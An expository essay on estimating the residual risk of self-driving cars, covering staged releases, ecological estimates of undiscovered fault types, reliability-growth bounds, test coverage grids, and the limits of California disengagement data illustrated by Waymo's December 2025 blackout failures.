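Before any driving, the company can be only 90% sure of getting through the first stage without a crash. Once it has done so, it can be at least 97.4% sure of driving the same distance again without one, compared with 50% in Littlewood and Strigini's example. The figure is at least 99.6% for a stage a tenth as long as the distance already driven, and at least 92.7% for one ten times as long. These figures hold for any value of $q$, because a high rate would probably have caused a crash already and a low rate is unlikely to cause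 one soon. But they depend on the 90%, and on the car and its surroundings staying the same.

Waymo manages its releases in a similar way, although it relies more on judgement. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria that the company reviews before approving a release, including predicted collision rates, compliance with traffic rules and behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists. A safety board then decides whether and how to release the software. It can install the release on part of the fleet first, limit the total mileage, divide that mileage among cities, or exclude conditions such as dense fog.

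Limiting the mileage of a bad release limits the number of people it can harm. Suppose a release causes 10.9 deaths per 100 million miles, ten times the rate for human drivers. On a fleet driving 4 million miles a week, it would cause a death about every 16 days on average. On 1% of that fleet, it would cause one about every four and a half years. The limit doesn't change the danger per mile, so a pedestrian who meets one of those cars is no safer.

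A small first stage also reveals only common failures. In two weeks, 1% of the fleet drives 80,000 miles. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 miles has a 55% chance of appearing in that time, but one that occurs once in 10 million miles has less than a 1% chance. The rarer failure will usually appear only after the company has expanded the release. Waymo's faulty school-bus software, for example, caused its first known failure only after the company had installed it on most of the fleet.

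Favarò and colleagues don't publish the thresholds for Waymo's criteria or the size of its mileage limits. They say that combining all the risks into a single figure is not currently achievable, so the company weighs the results together by judgement. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the miles driven before each expansion justified it. Frequent updates make this harder to judge even for Waymo, because a new release starts with no miles of its own, and the value of earlier miles depends on how sure the company is that the release hasn't made the car worse.

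## How many faults remain undiscovered?

A measured failure rate includes failures from faults that engineers have since repaired. Passengers still face the risk from the remaining faults, including those nobody has seen. Ecologists have a similar problem when they catch a limited number of insects in a rainforest, sort them into species, and have to estimate how many species they missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the ecologists' methods to software testing, and an analyst can apply them to a fleet by treating each type of failure as a species.

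### Estimating from failures seen once

Suppose a fleet has recorded 1,000 failures, and engineers have sorted them by cause into 60 types. They have seen 25 of these types only once and 10 of them twice. The discovery probability is the chance that the next recorded failure will be of a type not seen before. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed the usual estimate during their wartime codebreaking. It divides the number of types seen once, $f_1$, by the number of failures, $n$:

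$$\frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{25}{1000} = 2.5\%.$$

This works because the next failure is in almost the same position as each failure already in the record. For 25 of the 1,000 failures, no other failure in the record is of the same type. Each of those 25 would have been new to somebody who had seen the other 999, so the chance that the next failure is of a new type is about 2.5%.

The ecological statistician Anne Chao derived a lower bound on the number of unseen types, which also uses the number seen twice, $f_2$:

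$$\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2} = \frac{25^2}{2 \times 10} \approx 31.$$

There are therefore probably at least 91 types in all. (The full formula multiplies this by $(n-1)/n$, which makes no practical difference here.)

The discovery probability is more useful for safety than the figure of 31 unseen types, which doesn't show how often each type occurs. If the fleet recorded its 1,000 failures over 10 million miles, it had one failure every 10,000 miles. The unseen types cause 2.5% of failures, or one every 400,000 miles. This rate would remain if engineers repaired all 60 known types perfectly.

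Neither estimate is precise. With only 25 types seen once, a standard approximation gives the discovery probability a 95% range of about 1.2% to 3.8%. Chao's bound is even less stable. It would be 62 if engineers had seen five types twice instead of ten, and 16 if they had seen 20 twice.

The record also can't rule out a very large number of extremely rare types. Suppose there are 10,000 types that each account for one failure in 2 million. Together they cause 0.5% of failures, so they would supply only about five of the 25 types seen once. Chao's formula would still estimate 31 unseen types, even though nearly 10,000 were missing. The discovery probability would be about right, because it measures the unseen types' combined share of failures rather than their number.

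Analysts can also estimate what more driving would reveal. A formula that Böhme takes from ecology gives an estimate of about 17 new types in the next 1,000 failures and a discovery probability of about 1.1% after them. Ecologists usually avoid extrapolating beyond twice the original sample size.

### Repairs, clusters and categories

These estimates assume that failures are independent draws from a fixed mix of fault types. Repairing a fault during a trial breaks this assumption. If engineers repair a fault after its first failure, it cannot fail again, so its type stays in the "seen once" group however common it was. If they repaired every fault this quickly, the estimated discovery probability would be 100%. That would be correct, since every later failure would come from a new fault, but it would not show how soon the next failure would occur. The estimates therefore work best on failures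 from a single unchanged release, although this restriction leaves fewer failures to analyse.

Clusters of failures cause the opposite error. When seven Waymo cars drove into the same kind of freeway construction zone on one day, a rare type of failure would have been recorded seven times. Counting each situation once would correct this.

The choice of categories matters at least as much. If engineers sorted the same 1,000 failures more finely, they might get 80 types seen once and 20 seen twice. The discovery probability would rise to 8% and the bound to 160 unseen types. If they used a dozen broad categories such as "perception" and "planning", they might see every type many times, and both figures would be zero.

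Sorting mistakes have a similar effect. If ten of the 25 types seen once were misdescribed examples of common types, the discovery probability would fall to 1.5% and the bound to 11. In a study Böhme mentions, taxonomic experts correctly judged whether two pictures showed the same species of bumblebee only 60% of the time. Engineers probably find causes harder to agree on, as the two experts in the Volvo haul-truck study did.

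There is no natural unit for counting faults. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, point out that programmers identify a "fault" by the change that fixes it, and that many different changes could fix the same failures. They use the term "failure region" for the set of situations in which a particular repair stops the system failing. This is a sensible way to define a type of fault when estimating the risk left after repairs, although engineers may not know how much a repair covers until they have made it.

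### Böhme's tests on software

Böhme tested the estimates on six open-source programs. He used AFL, a testing tool that feeds a program millions of randomly altered inputs, and treated each path through the program's code as a species. He ran AFL ten times on each program, for 100 hours each time.

In a separate week-long run on an image library, AFL had tried about 125 million inputs after one day, and 95 paths had appeared only once. Dividing 95 by 125 million gives an estimated chance of less than one in a million that the next input would take a new path. This estimate changed smoothly during the run, whereas one based on the time since the last new path could change by a factor of 10,000 within seconds. A company that stops a trial because it hasn't found a new type of failure for a month is relying on the second, less stable kind of estimate.

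Estimates of the total number of paths were less reliable. For four of the six programs, they came within 10% of the benchmark in the first 12 hours, and for the other two this took 48 hours. The benchmark was based on the 100-hour runs, which may still have missed many paths. For libxml2, which reads XML files, the estimates after 48 hours put the total at roughly 9,900 paths. When Böhme extended those runs to 800 hours, AFL found an average of 10,846.

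The number of paths found in the image library also seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000 shortly before the six-hour mark, then rose quickly and eventually passed 5,000. Such jumps can happen when an input finally contains the exact code needed to reach another part of the program. Böhme compares this to a survey of the world's rainforests that leaves out Madagascar. The number of faults found in a fleet could jump in a similar way when the fleet first operates in new conditions.

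Böhme also argues that if testing has found no crashes, the discovery probability gives an upper bound on the chance that the next input will cause one, because a crash would be a new species. But this bound depends on how the tester sorts inputs into species. If all harmless inputs counted as one species, no species would have been seen just once after a few tests, and the estimated risk would be zero. The bound from failure-free driving, $3/n$, doesn't depend on how harmless inputs are sorted.

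### Blind-spot mass

Seeing a situation once may not be enough to train or test a system on it. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, therefore measure how much of real use consists of situations that appear fewer than $\tau$ times in the data:

$$B_n(\tau) = \sum_x P(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{N_n(x) < \tau\}.$$

Here $P(x)$ is how often situation $x$ occurs in use, and $N_n(x)$ is the number of times it appears in $n$ samples. The last term is 1 if $N_n(x)$ is below $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. When $\tau$ is 1, the blind-spot mass is the discovery probability.

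Pal and colleagues tried this on movement data from wearable sensors and on hospital records. One set of movement data had 1,674 short recordings of 12 activities, an average of 140 per activity. When they divided the activities further by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of the movement, 94.9% of the data fell into situations with fewer than five examples. They got the same figure for 275 hospital admissions grouped by diagnosis code, where only 14 shared a code with at least four others.

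The match only weakly supports Pal and colleagues' argument that poor coverage is a general property of machine learning. They chose how finely to divide the movements, and dividing a fixed amount of data into more categories can push the blind-spot mass towards 100%. In a public dataset of two people's movements, it rose each time they increased the number of categories, from 14 to 44 and then to 78.

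Pal and colleagues also didn't use Good and Turing's estimate to calculate the reported figures, although their paper presents the method as an application of it. They set $P(x)$ equal to each situation's share of the sample, so a situation that never appeared has a probability of zero. For $\tau = 1$ this calculation always gives zero.

A system with a high blind-spot mass may still handle the situations it has rarely encountered. For example, a car that has encountered only three cyclists towing trailers may handle the fourth well because it has encountered thousands of other cyclists. The measure is more useful for deciding what data to collect next than for predicting failures, especially in the version that gives more weight to dangerous situations.

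### Many rare faults

Finding and fixing faults works well if a few of them cause most failures. It works very badly if the same number of failures comes from a great many rare faults. A fault that causes failures at a rate $\lambda$ per mile has a chance $e^{-\lambda t}$ of causing none in $t$ miles. If engineers perfectly repair every fault after its first failure, $N$ such faults leave an expected failure rate of

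$$N\lambda e^{-\lambda t}.$$

The table compares two fleets that start with the same failure rate and then drive 5 million miles.

| | 100 faults, each causing one failure per million miles | 100,000 faults, each causing one failure per billion miles |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per million miles at the start | 100 | 100 |
| Faults found and repaired | 99 | 499 |
| Failures per million miles afterwards | 0.7 | 99.5 |
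| Reduction | 99.3% | 0.5% |

The engineers whose system has 100,000 rare faults repair five times as many faults as the other engineers, but the failure rate barely falls. Cutting it by 99.3% would take 5 billion miles of driving, or about 24 years for Waymo's fleet at its mid-2026 pace.

A developer could tell these fleets apart by leaving the software unchanged until it had failed 1,000 times. With 100 common faults, each would have caused about ten failures, and the discovery probability would be close to zero. With 100,000 rare faults, about 990 would have caused one failure and five would have caused two, so the discovery probability would be 99%. Chao's formula would then give about 98,000 unseen faults, which is nearly right because all the faults have the same failure rate. But no company would wait for 1,000 serious crashes, so this check is practical only for minor failures.

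Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, derive a limit that holds whatever the individual failure rates are. A fault with a high rate has probably failed already, and engineers have repaired it. One with a very low rate probably remains but does little harm. The worst case is in between, at $\lambda = 1/t$, where a fault contributes an expected $1/(et)$ failures per mile, with $e \approx 2.718$. The expected failure rate from $N$ faults is therefore at most

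$$\frac{N}{et}.$$

After 5 million miles, 100 faults can cause at most about one failure per 136,000 miles. For 100,000 faults, the limit is one per 136 miles, which is too high to be useful. An analyst needs an upper limit on the number of faults to use the formula, but Chao's bound is a lower limit.

Real faults probably have different failure rates. In *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield cite earlier research suggesting that the rates follow a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the rates form a bell curve. The rates can span many powers of ten, so early repairs bring the largest gains, as Adams found with mainframes. In the simplest case, where faults are spread evenly across the powers of ten, each further tenfold improvement takes ten times as much driving.

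### Koopman and Wagner's argument

In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), the engineer Philip Koopman made a similar comparison for driverless cars. In his example, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles and drives a billion miles in testing. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, the developer sees each about ten times. If there are 100,000, the developer sees only 1% of them, and fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

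*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) argues that if individually rare events add up to a large risk, known as a heavy tail, finding enough of the unknown hazards before release could be too expensive. The paper gives the example of a developer with 100 million miles of recorded driving, 10 billion miles of simulation based on those recordings, and 10 million miles of road tests. An event that happens on average once in 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being absent from the recordings and a 90% chance of being absent from the road tests. Simulating more miles doesn't help if nothing in the recordings leads the developer to simulate the event.

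Koopman and Wagner propose releasing cars once testing and sound engineering support a reasonable expectation that they are safe, and then responding to every incident, including near misses. This would show sooner whether the expectation was wrong. But if each incident has a different cause, fixing the causes one at a time will reduce the risk as slowly after release as before.

The argument depends on how much each repair fixes. Suppose the 100,000 rare faults fall into 100 groups of 1,000, and one repair removes a whole group. Each group causes one failure per million miles, just as each of the 100 common faults did, so the developer can again remove nearly all the risk in 5 million miles. For example, a car might fail to recognise road workers' stop signs in thousands of combinations of lighting, clothing and background. A repair that teaches it only the recorded combination removes almost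 none of this risk, while one that teaches it to recognise hand-held signs in general removes most of it. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) also recommends using road data to identify whole classes of unusual situations.

In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman doubts that developers can do this well enough. He notes that a hazard may be a new combination of familiar things. A person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign looks much like a road worker holding one, but a car should stop and then drive on at the fixed sign, and wait at the worker's. He adds that retraining may not fix a known problem, and cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses. But one failed repair doesn't show that most repairs are narrow. Koopman also put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" in his 2018 slides. A company could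 measure the effect of its repairs by testing each one on related situations that it had not used to develop the repair.

### What ISO 21448 asks for

The international standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, for example when a camera works as designed but cannot cope with glare. It sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. Companies must evaluate the risk from known hazardous scenarios directly. They must also show that "residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets the acceptance criteria with sufficient confidence", a requirement quoted in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024).

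A company may therefore leave some hazardous scenarios undiscovered, but it has to show that they are rare or mild enough. Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023), in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, note that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating this risk but gives no way to measure the number or likelihood of hazardous scenarios. They reviewed 159 articles on generating test scenarios and concluded that the existing techniques did not meet the standard's requirements.

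The discovery probability could supply part of the evidence. In the earlier example, unseen types of failure occurred once every 400,000 miles. If one in 1,000 of these failures were fatal, they would cause a death every 400 million miles, a rate the company could compare with its acceptance criterion. The assumed share of fatal failures is the weak point in this calculation, because engineers can estimate it only from known types of failure, and the unseen types may be more dangerous.

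The standard also requires a plan for monitoring vehicles after release, because new hazards may appear and traffic conditions may change. Reichenbächer and colleagues, two of whom work at Mercedes-Benz, are developing a way to use recordings from customers' cars to estimate how often different scenarios occur. This would help a company show that its tests represent real traffic.

### Which kind of testing leaves a safer car?

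Frankl and colleagues compare testing methods by how often the system will fail after engineers repair every fault the tests exposed. Zhao and colleagues' comparison of ordinary driving with directed (deliberately chosen) tests is the simplest case of this model, with only one fault. When there are several faults, one method can find far more of them than another and still leave the system less safe.

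Suppose fault $i$ causes a failure in a fraction $q_i$ of ordinary scenarios, and a directed test has a chance $d_i$ of exposing it. If the faults affect separate situations and each repair is perfect, the expected failure probability after $t$ tests is

$$\sum_i q_i(1-q_i)^t \quad \text{for ordinary driving, and} \quad \sum_i q_i(1-d_i)^t \quad \text{for directed tests.}$$

Suppose a hypothetical car has one common fault, which causes a failure in one in 10,000 ordinary scenarios, and 20 rare faults, each of which causes a failure in one in 10 million. The testers concentrate on unusual situations, so each directed test has a one in 1,000 chance of exposing any given rare fault but only a one in 100,000 chance of exposing the common one.

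| Testing | Expected number of faults found | Expected failures per million ordinary scenarios afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 102 |
| 20,000 ordinary scenarios | 0.9 | 16 |
| 20,000 directed tests | 20.2 | 82 |
| Both | 20.9 | 11 |

The directed tests find more than 20 times as many faults as ordinary driving but leave the car failing about five times as often. If engineers had already repaired the common fault, the directed tests would remove nearly all of the remaining two failures per million scenarios, while ordinary driving would remove hardly any.

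Results vary widely around the averages. After 20,000 ordinary scenarios, there is an 86% chance that engineers have found the common fault, which leaves about two failures per million. If they haven't, the rate is still about 102 per million. No car ends up close to the average of 16. Frankl and colleagues note that a developer might reasonably prefer a method with a smaller average gain if its results vary less.

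The model counts every failure equally, but if the common fault makes the car brake a little late for speed bumps and the rare ones make it hit pedestrians, directed tests are clearly the better choice. Simulation can also make directed tests much cheaper, so comparing equal numbers of tests may not be the fairest comparison.

### Partial repairs and new faults

All these calculations assume that a repair removes a fault completely and adds no others. Suppose instead that each repair fixes a fault in only half of the situations that trigger it, which halves the fault's failure rate. Over 5 million miles, the fleet with 100 common faults would then cut its failure rate by about 76%, to 24 failures per million miles. Perfect repairs would cut it by 99.3%, to 0.7 failures per million miles.

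Slow diagnosis has a similar effect. If engineers need several failures to diagnose a fault, Bishop and Bloomfield multiply their limit by the number of failures needed, so a team that needs five has a limit five times as high.

Faults introduced by repairs matter most when each repair lowers the failure rate only slightly. Suppose one repair in 100 introduces a fault that causes a failure every million miles. In the fleet with 100,000 rare faults, engineers make about 499 repairs in 5 million miles and introduce about five new faults. They find and repair most of these, but on average one remains, which adds one failure per million miles, while the repairs removed only 0.5. The fleet ends with about 100.5 failures per million miles, slightly more than it started with. In the fleet with 100 common faults, engineers make only 99 repairs, mostly early on, so they have time to find nearly every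 new fault, and the failure rate still falls by more than 99%.

Bishop and Bloomfield argue that a faulty repair makes little difference in the long run, because the new fault is subject to the same limit as the old ones. But the mileage used to calculate the new fault's limit has to be counted from the repair. After a fleet has driven 100,000 miles on an update, a new fault can still contribute an expected failure rate of up to one per 270,000 miles. For a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, the limit after a week is one failure per 11 million miles. The discovery probability for the previous release doesn't cover this risk, because that release didn't contain the new fault.

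## Which faults can a trial miss however long it runs?

A trial will miss a fault, however long it runs, if it never includes the conditions that trigger the fault. The chance of missing a fault after $t$ scenarios is $(1-q)^t$, where $q$ is the chance that the fault causes a failure in any one scenario. We have assumed so far that $q$ is positive, which means the chance of missing the fault shrinks towards zero as the trial gets longer. Without the triggering conditions, $q$ is zero and the chance of missing the fault stays at 100%.

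Suppose a share $s$ of real use takes place in conditions that the trial leaves out. The failure rate in use is then

$$(1-s)\,\lambda_{\text{in}} + s\,\lambda_{\text{out}},$$

where $\lambda_{\text{in}}$ is the rate in the trial's conditions and $\lambda_{\text{out}}$ is the rate everywhere else. More miles give a more precise estimate of $\lambda_{\text{in}}$ but no information about $\lambda_{\text{out}}$. If a car fails once per million miles in the trial's conditions and once per 1,000 miles elsewhere, and 2% of its use is elsewhere, it will fail about 21 times per million miles. A trial of any length will put the figure at one. Statisticians call this kind of error bias, as opposed to sampling error, which shrinks as the data grow.

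Missing conditions are one source of bias, but a fault can also stay hidden because a person steps in, because the fleet is too small to trigger it, or because nobody records the failure.

### Places, weather and road customs

In Las Vegas, the company Vay trains people to drive cars by remote control. Hans and Adamy (2025), in *Learning from Disengagements*, analysed more than 14,000 km of this driving. All of it took place in daylight, on streets with a speed limit of 35 mph or less, and without rain, snow or ice. Another 14 million km under the same rules would not show how the system performs on a wet road at night. The limits are sensible for training, and the record is misleading only when applied to other conditions.

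Software trained on data from a few places may also fail elsewhere. In *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm*, Yoo, Huang and colleagues (2026) found 647 papers that introduced new real driving datasets, together covering nearly 50 countries. But most research relies on three datasets from a handful of cities in the United States, Germany and Singapore.

To see what this narrow range might hide, they ran Alpamayo 1.5, a recent model that plans a car's path, on recordings from India and from bad weather in Northern Europe, without extra training on either. The model misread traffic lights, gave priority to the wrong road users, misinterpreted scenes and performed poorly when people behaved unpredictably. SAM3, a general model that outlines objects in images, missed emergency vehicles with an unfamiliar regional design.

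Yoo and colleagues call this evidence qualitative. Their examples show that such failures exist, but not how often they happen or whether the model fails less in familiar cities. The cause is also uncertain, because the recordings came from different sensors as well as different places. They cite earlier work in which small changes in a sensor's position made a model much less accurate, so differences in the camera, rather than the country, may have caused some of the failures.

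Robotaxi companies reduce this problem by collecting data in each new city before they open there, but that doesn't help with conditions that occur once in several decades. After a power cut in December 2025 left Waymo's cars standing in San Francisco's streets, Koopman argued that regulators should demand "some sort of proof that the earthquake scenario will be handled properly" (Insurance Journal, *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025).

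The trial has no data on earthquakes, although they are a known hazard in San Francisco. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists gas leaks, fires and damaged roads after an earthquake as foreseeable events. The city wants companies to rehearse their emergency plans with public agencies, mainly in tabletop exercises. These exercises can expose a bad plan, but they don't test how the driving software would respond to a collapsed road.

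### What the safety driver hides

A trial can include the conditions that cause a failure and still miss it because the safety driver intervenes first. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles, and its safety driver corrects 99 out of 100 before they lead to a failure. The trial will record one failure per million miles. Driving ten times as far will make that estimate more precise, but the rate without the driver would be 100 times as high.

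Engineers can count takeovers instead, but each takeover depends on a person's judgement that something was about to go wrong. In the Las Vegas training, a safety driver sat in the car and intervened when the remote driver broke a traffic rule, departed from an announced manoeuvre or created a potentially unsafe situation. Hans and Adamy sorted 183 of these interventions by cause. One category was braking too late for a sign, though some of those remote drivers might have stopped in time without the intervention. Interventions became much rarer over each trainee's first 400 km. Hans and Adamy attribute this to learning, but the safety drivers may also have come to trust their trainees and waited longer before intervening.

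Replaying an interrupted event in simulation can suggest how it would have ended, though errors in the simulator can make the result wrong. Waymo, which has a commercial interest in the matter, argues that "no amount of simulation" or supervised driving can replace driverless miles.

The narrower claim that supervised miles can't directly measure what follows an uncorrected mistake is convincing. But they can still expose the mistake itself, and in the example they would do so 100 times per million miles, at far less risk to the public.

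The main objection to learning from driverless miles is that other people bear the risk. In *New CA DMV Numbers*, the campaign group Consumer Watchdog attacks Uber's plan to use robotaxis with Nuro's technology and says that Californians shouldn't be "guinea pigs". Local News Matters similarly argues that San Francisco's residents and visitors provided Waymo with valuable research during the power cut. In the example, removing the safety driver would add as many as 99 failures per million miles, and some of the people harmed would never have agreed to take part.

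This is a good reason to remove common mistakes under supervision first, then start driverless operation with only a few cars. But some faults never appear in a small fleet.

### Faults that need a large fleet

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They also sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

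Waymo had introduced these checks early in its deployment, and says they worked during smaller outages. The Voice of San Francisco reports testimony by Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, that the cars also handled the early stages of this blackout without much trouble. As the cars met more dark junctions towards evening, their requests increasingly overloaded the remote service.

Suppose ten remote workers can each answer two requests a minute, and each car has to request a check at a junction once every ten minutes of driving. A fleet of 100 cars sends ten requests a minute, half of what the workers can handle, so cars hardly wait. A fleet of 800 would send 80 a minute if all its cars kept moving, but the workers can answer only 20. Each car therefore gets an answer once every 40 minutes on average. It spends ten of those minutes driving and 30 waiting, probably in the middle of a junction.

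The smaller fleet could run for years without revealing this fault. Hiring more workers as the fleet grows may not prevent it if the company bases staffing on an ordinary day, when the cars ask for help at different times.

In San Francisco, 829 Waymo cars were operating in the affected area, and they stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times, according to Waymo figures that SFMTA quotes. In 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. One stationary car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. City dispatchers rang Waymo's emergency line 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold.

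Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this appeared to be an "operational management failure", not a failure of the cars' software. An engineer who examined a single car's log might well agree, because the log would record only low confidence at a junction, a request for help and a wait. The fault lay in the design of the whole service, which made many cars depend on the same few people at the same time.

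In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points to pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Freeing them may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if the system treats every car as independent. He also speculates that the method of sorting and assigning requests may have made the delays worse than a staff shortage alone would have.

Jain said Waymo can now tell its whole fleet about a regional outage, so that cars at dark signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (ABC7 News, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). This should prevent a repeat of the same backlog, but it relies on a working connection to the cars, and an earthquake could cut the power and the mobile network together.

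An earlier warning came on 8 June 2025, during another emergency in the city, when dispatchers made five calls to Waymo, lasting 38 minutes in total, without getting an effective response. According to SFMTA, Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message. An engineer who searched only the cars' driving logs would not have found those calls.

### Failures that the cars do not record

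Some failures leave no useful entry in the vehicle's log because the car never detects them. Smith mentions a Waymo car that did not detect a stowaway in its boot. If no sensor covers the boot, such a trip looks normal in the log, and the company learns about the stowaway only if somebody reports it.

In other cases, the car records the event but not the harm. A log can show that a car stood still for 20 minutes and that an ambulance stopped behind it, but not which call the ambulance was answering or how late it arrived. The city had to find those details in its own dispatch records.

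Outside records have gaps too. For the afternoon and evening of the power cut, SFMTA found 42 separate incidents involving autonomous vehicles, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Waymo logged 1,593 stops over roughly the same hours. Some reports covered several cars, but outsiders clearly reported only a small share of the stops. City staff were busy with the emergency, and transport controllers mentioned further incidents that nobody wrote down.

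An analyst can estimate how many failures two overlapping records have both missed, using a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose a company's logs identify 80 failures, outsiders report 50, and 40 appear in both. The logs then contain 40 of the 50 failures that outsiders reported, or 80%. If they contain the same share of all failures, there were 100 in total, and ten appear in neither record. But this assumes that outsiders are as likely to notice a failure that is in the logs as one that isn't. The estimate also leaves out any kind of failure that neither the cars nor outsiders could have detected.

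### Treating compliance data as a safety ranking

Companies also send some of their trial data to regulators, and others then use it for purposes the regulator never intended. Consumer Watchdog, for example, divided each company's California test mileage for the year to November 2025 by its number of disengagements in that period.

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
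|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

The California DMV warns against using the reports to compare companies, describing them in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) as "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". Ranking companies by the table would make Zoox's cars look three times as good as Waymo's.

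Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, explain why such comparisons fail. They describe four kinds of mismatch between the data and the claim, and all four affect this table:

- Construct mismatch occurs when the event counted is not the quality of interest. A disengagement may reflect a cautious safety driver, and a car whose driver rarely takes over is not necessarily safe.
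- Exposure mismatch occurs when the count ignores how many opportunities there were for the event. The table divides by miles, which helps, but a mile of empty road offers fewer chances to fail than a mile past a school.
- Domain mismatch occurs when the systems work in different conditions, or when somebody applies the result to conditions outside the data. Each company chose its own test routes.
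- Capture and governance mismatch concerns who decides what to record and who can check it. Each company decided which of its takeovers met the definition, and outsiders had no access to the logs.

The reports also omit driving in simulation, on private roads, in other states and under a deployment permit, which covers commercial service. Omitting deployment driving leaves out most of Waymo's driving in California. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) puts Waymo's total at 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025.

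Lin and colleagues offer no new data for their argument, but a small example supports it. Suppose two companies run identical cars that disengage once every 1,000 miles in a city centre and once every 50,000 miles in quiet suburbs. One company drives 90% of its test miles in the centre and averages 1,109 miles per disengagement. The other drives 10% there and averages 8,475. The second company's cars seem nearly eight times as good, and further driving would only make this false difference look more certain.

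The figures are still useful. Zoox's cars drove 94 times as far per disengagement as Nuro's, and Nuro's own figure fell from 2,044 miles to 646 in a year, so a regulator has good reason to ask Nuro what happened. The count alone can't show whether Nuro moved to harder streets or told its drivers to take over sooner, or whether its software got worse.

Lin and colleagues recommend working backwards from the claim. Before using operational data to compare systems, an evaluator would specify the ability in question, the opportunities to fail, the conditions, the recording method and who has access to the data. Ideally, this happens before deployment, because a company can't later recover data it never logged. Lin and colleagues accept that the operator usually has the best data and also an interest in the result, and they suggest outside audits and independent replication to reduce this conflict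 of interest.

### What California's new rules changed

In April 2026, California replaced disengagement reports with several narrower measures. Companies must now report takeovers that respond to a system failure, cars that become stuck in a traffic lane, and total miles. These requirements also apply to commercial service, which the old disengagement reports left out. During testing, companies must also report hard braking on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph. Braking counts as hard if it exceeds 5 m/s² for at least half a second and cuts the car's speed by 3 m/s or more.

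The California State Assembly notes that the DMV had known about stuck cars only from social media and the news. Companies must now report how long each car was stuck, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several of their cars were stuck at once. The last of these could reveal a fleet-scale fault.

However, a stop counts as an "immobilization" only if somebody has to retrieve the car or drive it, at the scene or remotely. On Waymo's figures, no more than about 64 of the 1,593 stops during the power cut would qualify. The other 96% would not count, however long the car blocked the road, because it eventually drove on.

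The new takeover report has a similar weakness, because the California DMV excludes precautionary takeovers from it. If a safety driver brakes because the car hasn't reacted to a road worker's stop sign, every component may seem to be working normally. The company then has to classify the takeover as a system failure or a precaution, and two companies could reasonably decide differently.

Mileage from commercial service gives analysts a better denominator than they had before, but a total that doesn't separate city centres from suburbs would still make the two identical companies in the example look very different.

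### Measuring coverage

California requires a company to drive at least 50,000 test miles for a light vehicle "throughout the intended operational design domain", according to the California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. The company therefore needs a way to check that its miles were spread across the domain.

Testers usually divide the domain into cells and count how many the tests have reached. Five kinds of weather, four levels of light, six types of road, five speed bands and five levels of traffic make 3,000 combinations. If 50,000 miles were spread evenly, each cell would get about 17 miles. Ordinary driving is very uneven, and a cell that accounts for one mile in 100,000 would get half a mile on average.

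A less demanding measure requires each pair of values, such as snow and darkness, to occur together at least once. This grid has 249 such pairs, and a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover them all. Those tests may still miss a fault that occurs only on a snowy freeway in darkness.

The percentage of cells filled depends heavily on their size. Cavaleri and colleagues use a grid to measure how varied the interactions in their simulated tests are. Each time a car changes its plan because of another vehicle, a traffic light or a sign, they record how far the planned position moved forwards or backwards and to either side. They divide each direction into ten intervals, with an extra one for extreme cases, and note that larger cells make different interactions harder to tell apart. Suppose 120 interactions fill 80 cells of a ten-by-ten grid, or 80%. On a twenty-by-twenty grid, the same 120 interactions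 can fill at most 120 of the 400 cells, or 30%.

Covering every cell doesn't by itself put a useful limit on risk. A cell for rain, darkness and a speed of 30 to 40 mph contains countless scenarios, and the car may handle one and crash in the next. By the formula for failure-free driving, one clean run chosen at random from a cell rules out only failure probabilities above 95% in that cell, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 clean runs per cell, or 900,000 for the whole grid. An analyst can combine results across cells to get a tighter overall limit, but only by drawing the runs at random within each cell and knowing how often each cell occurs in real use.

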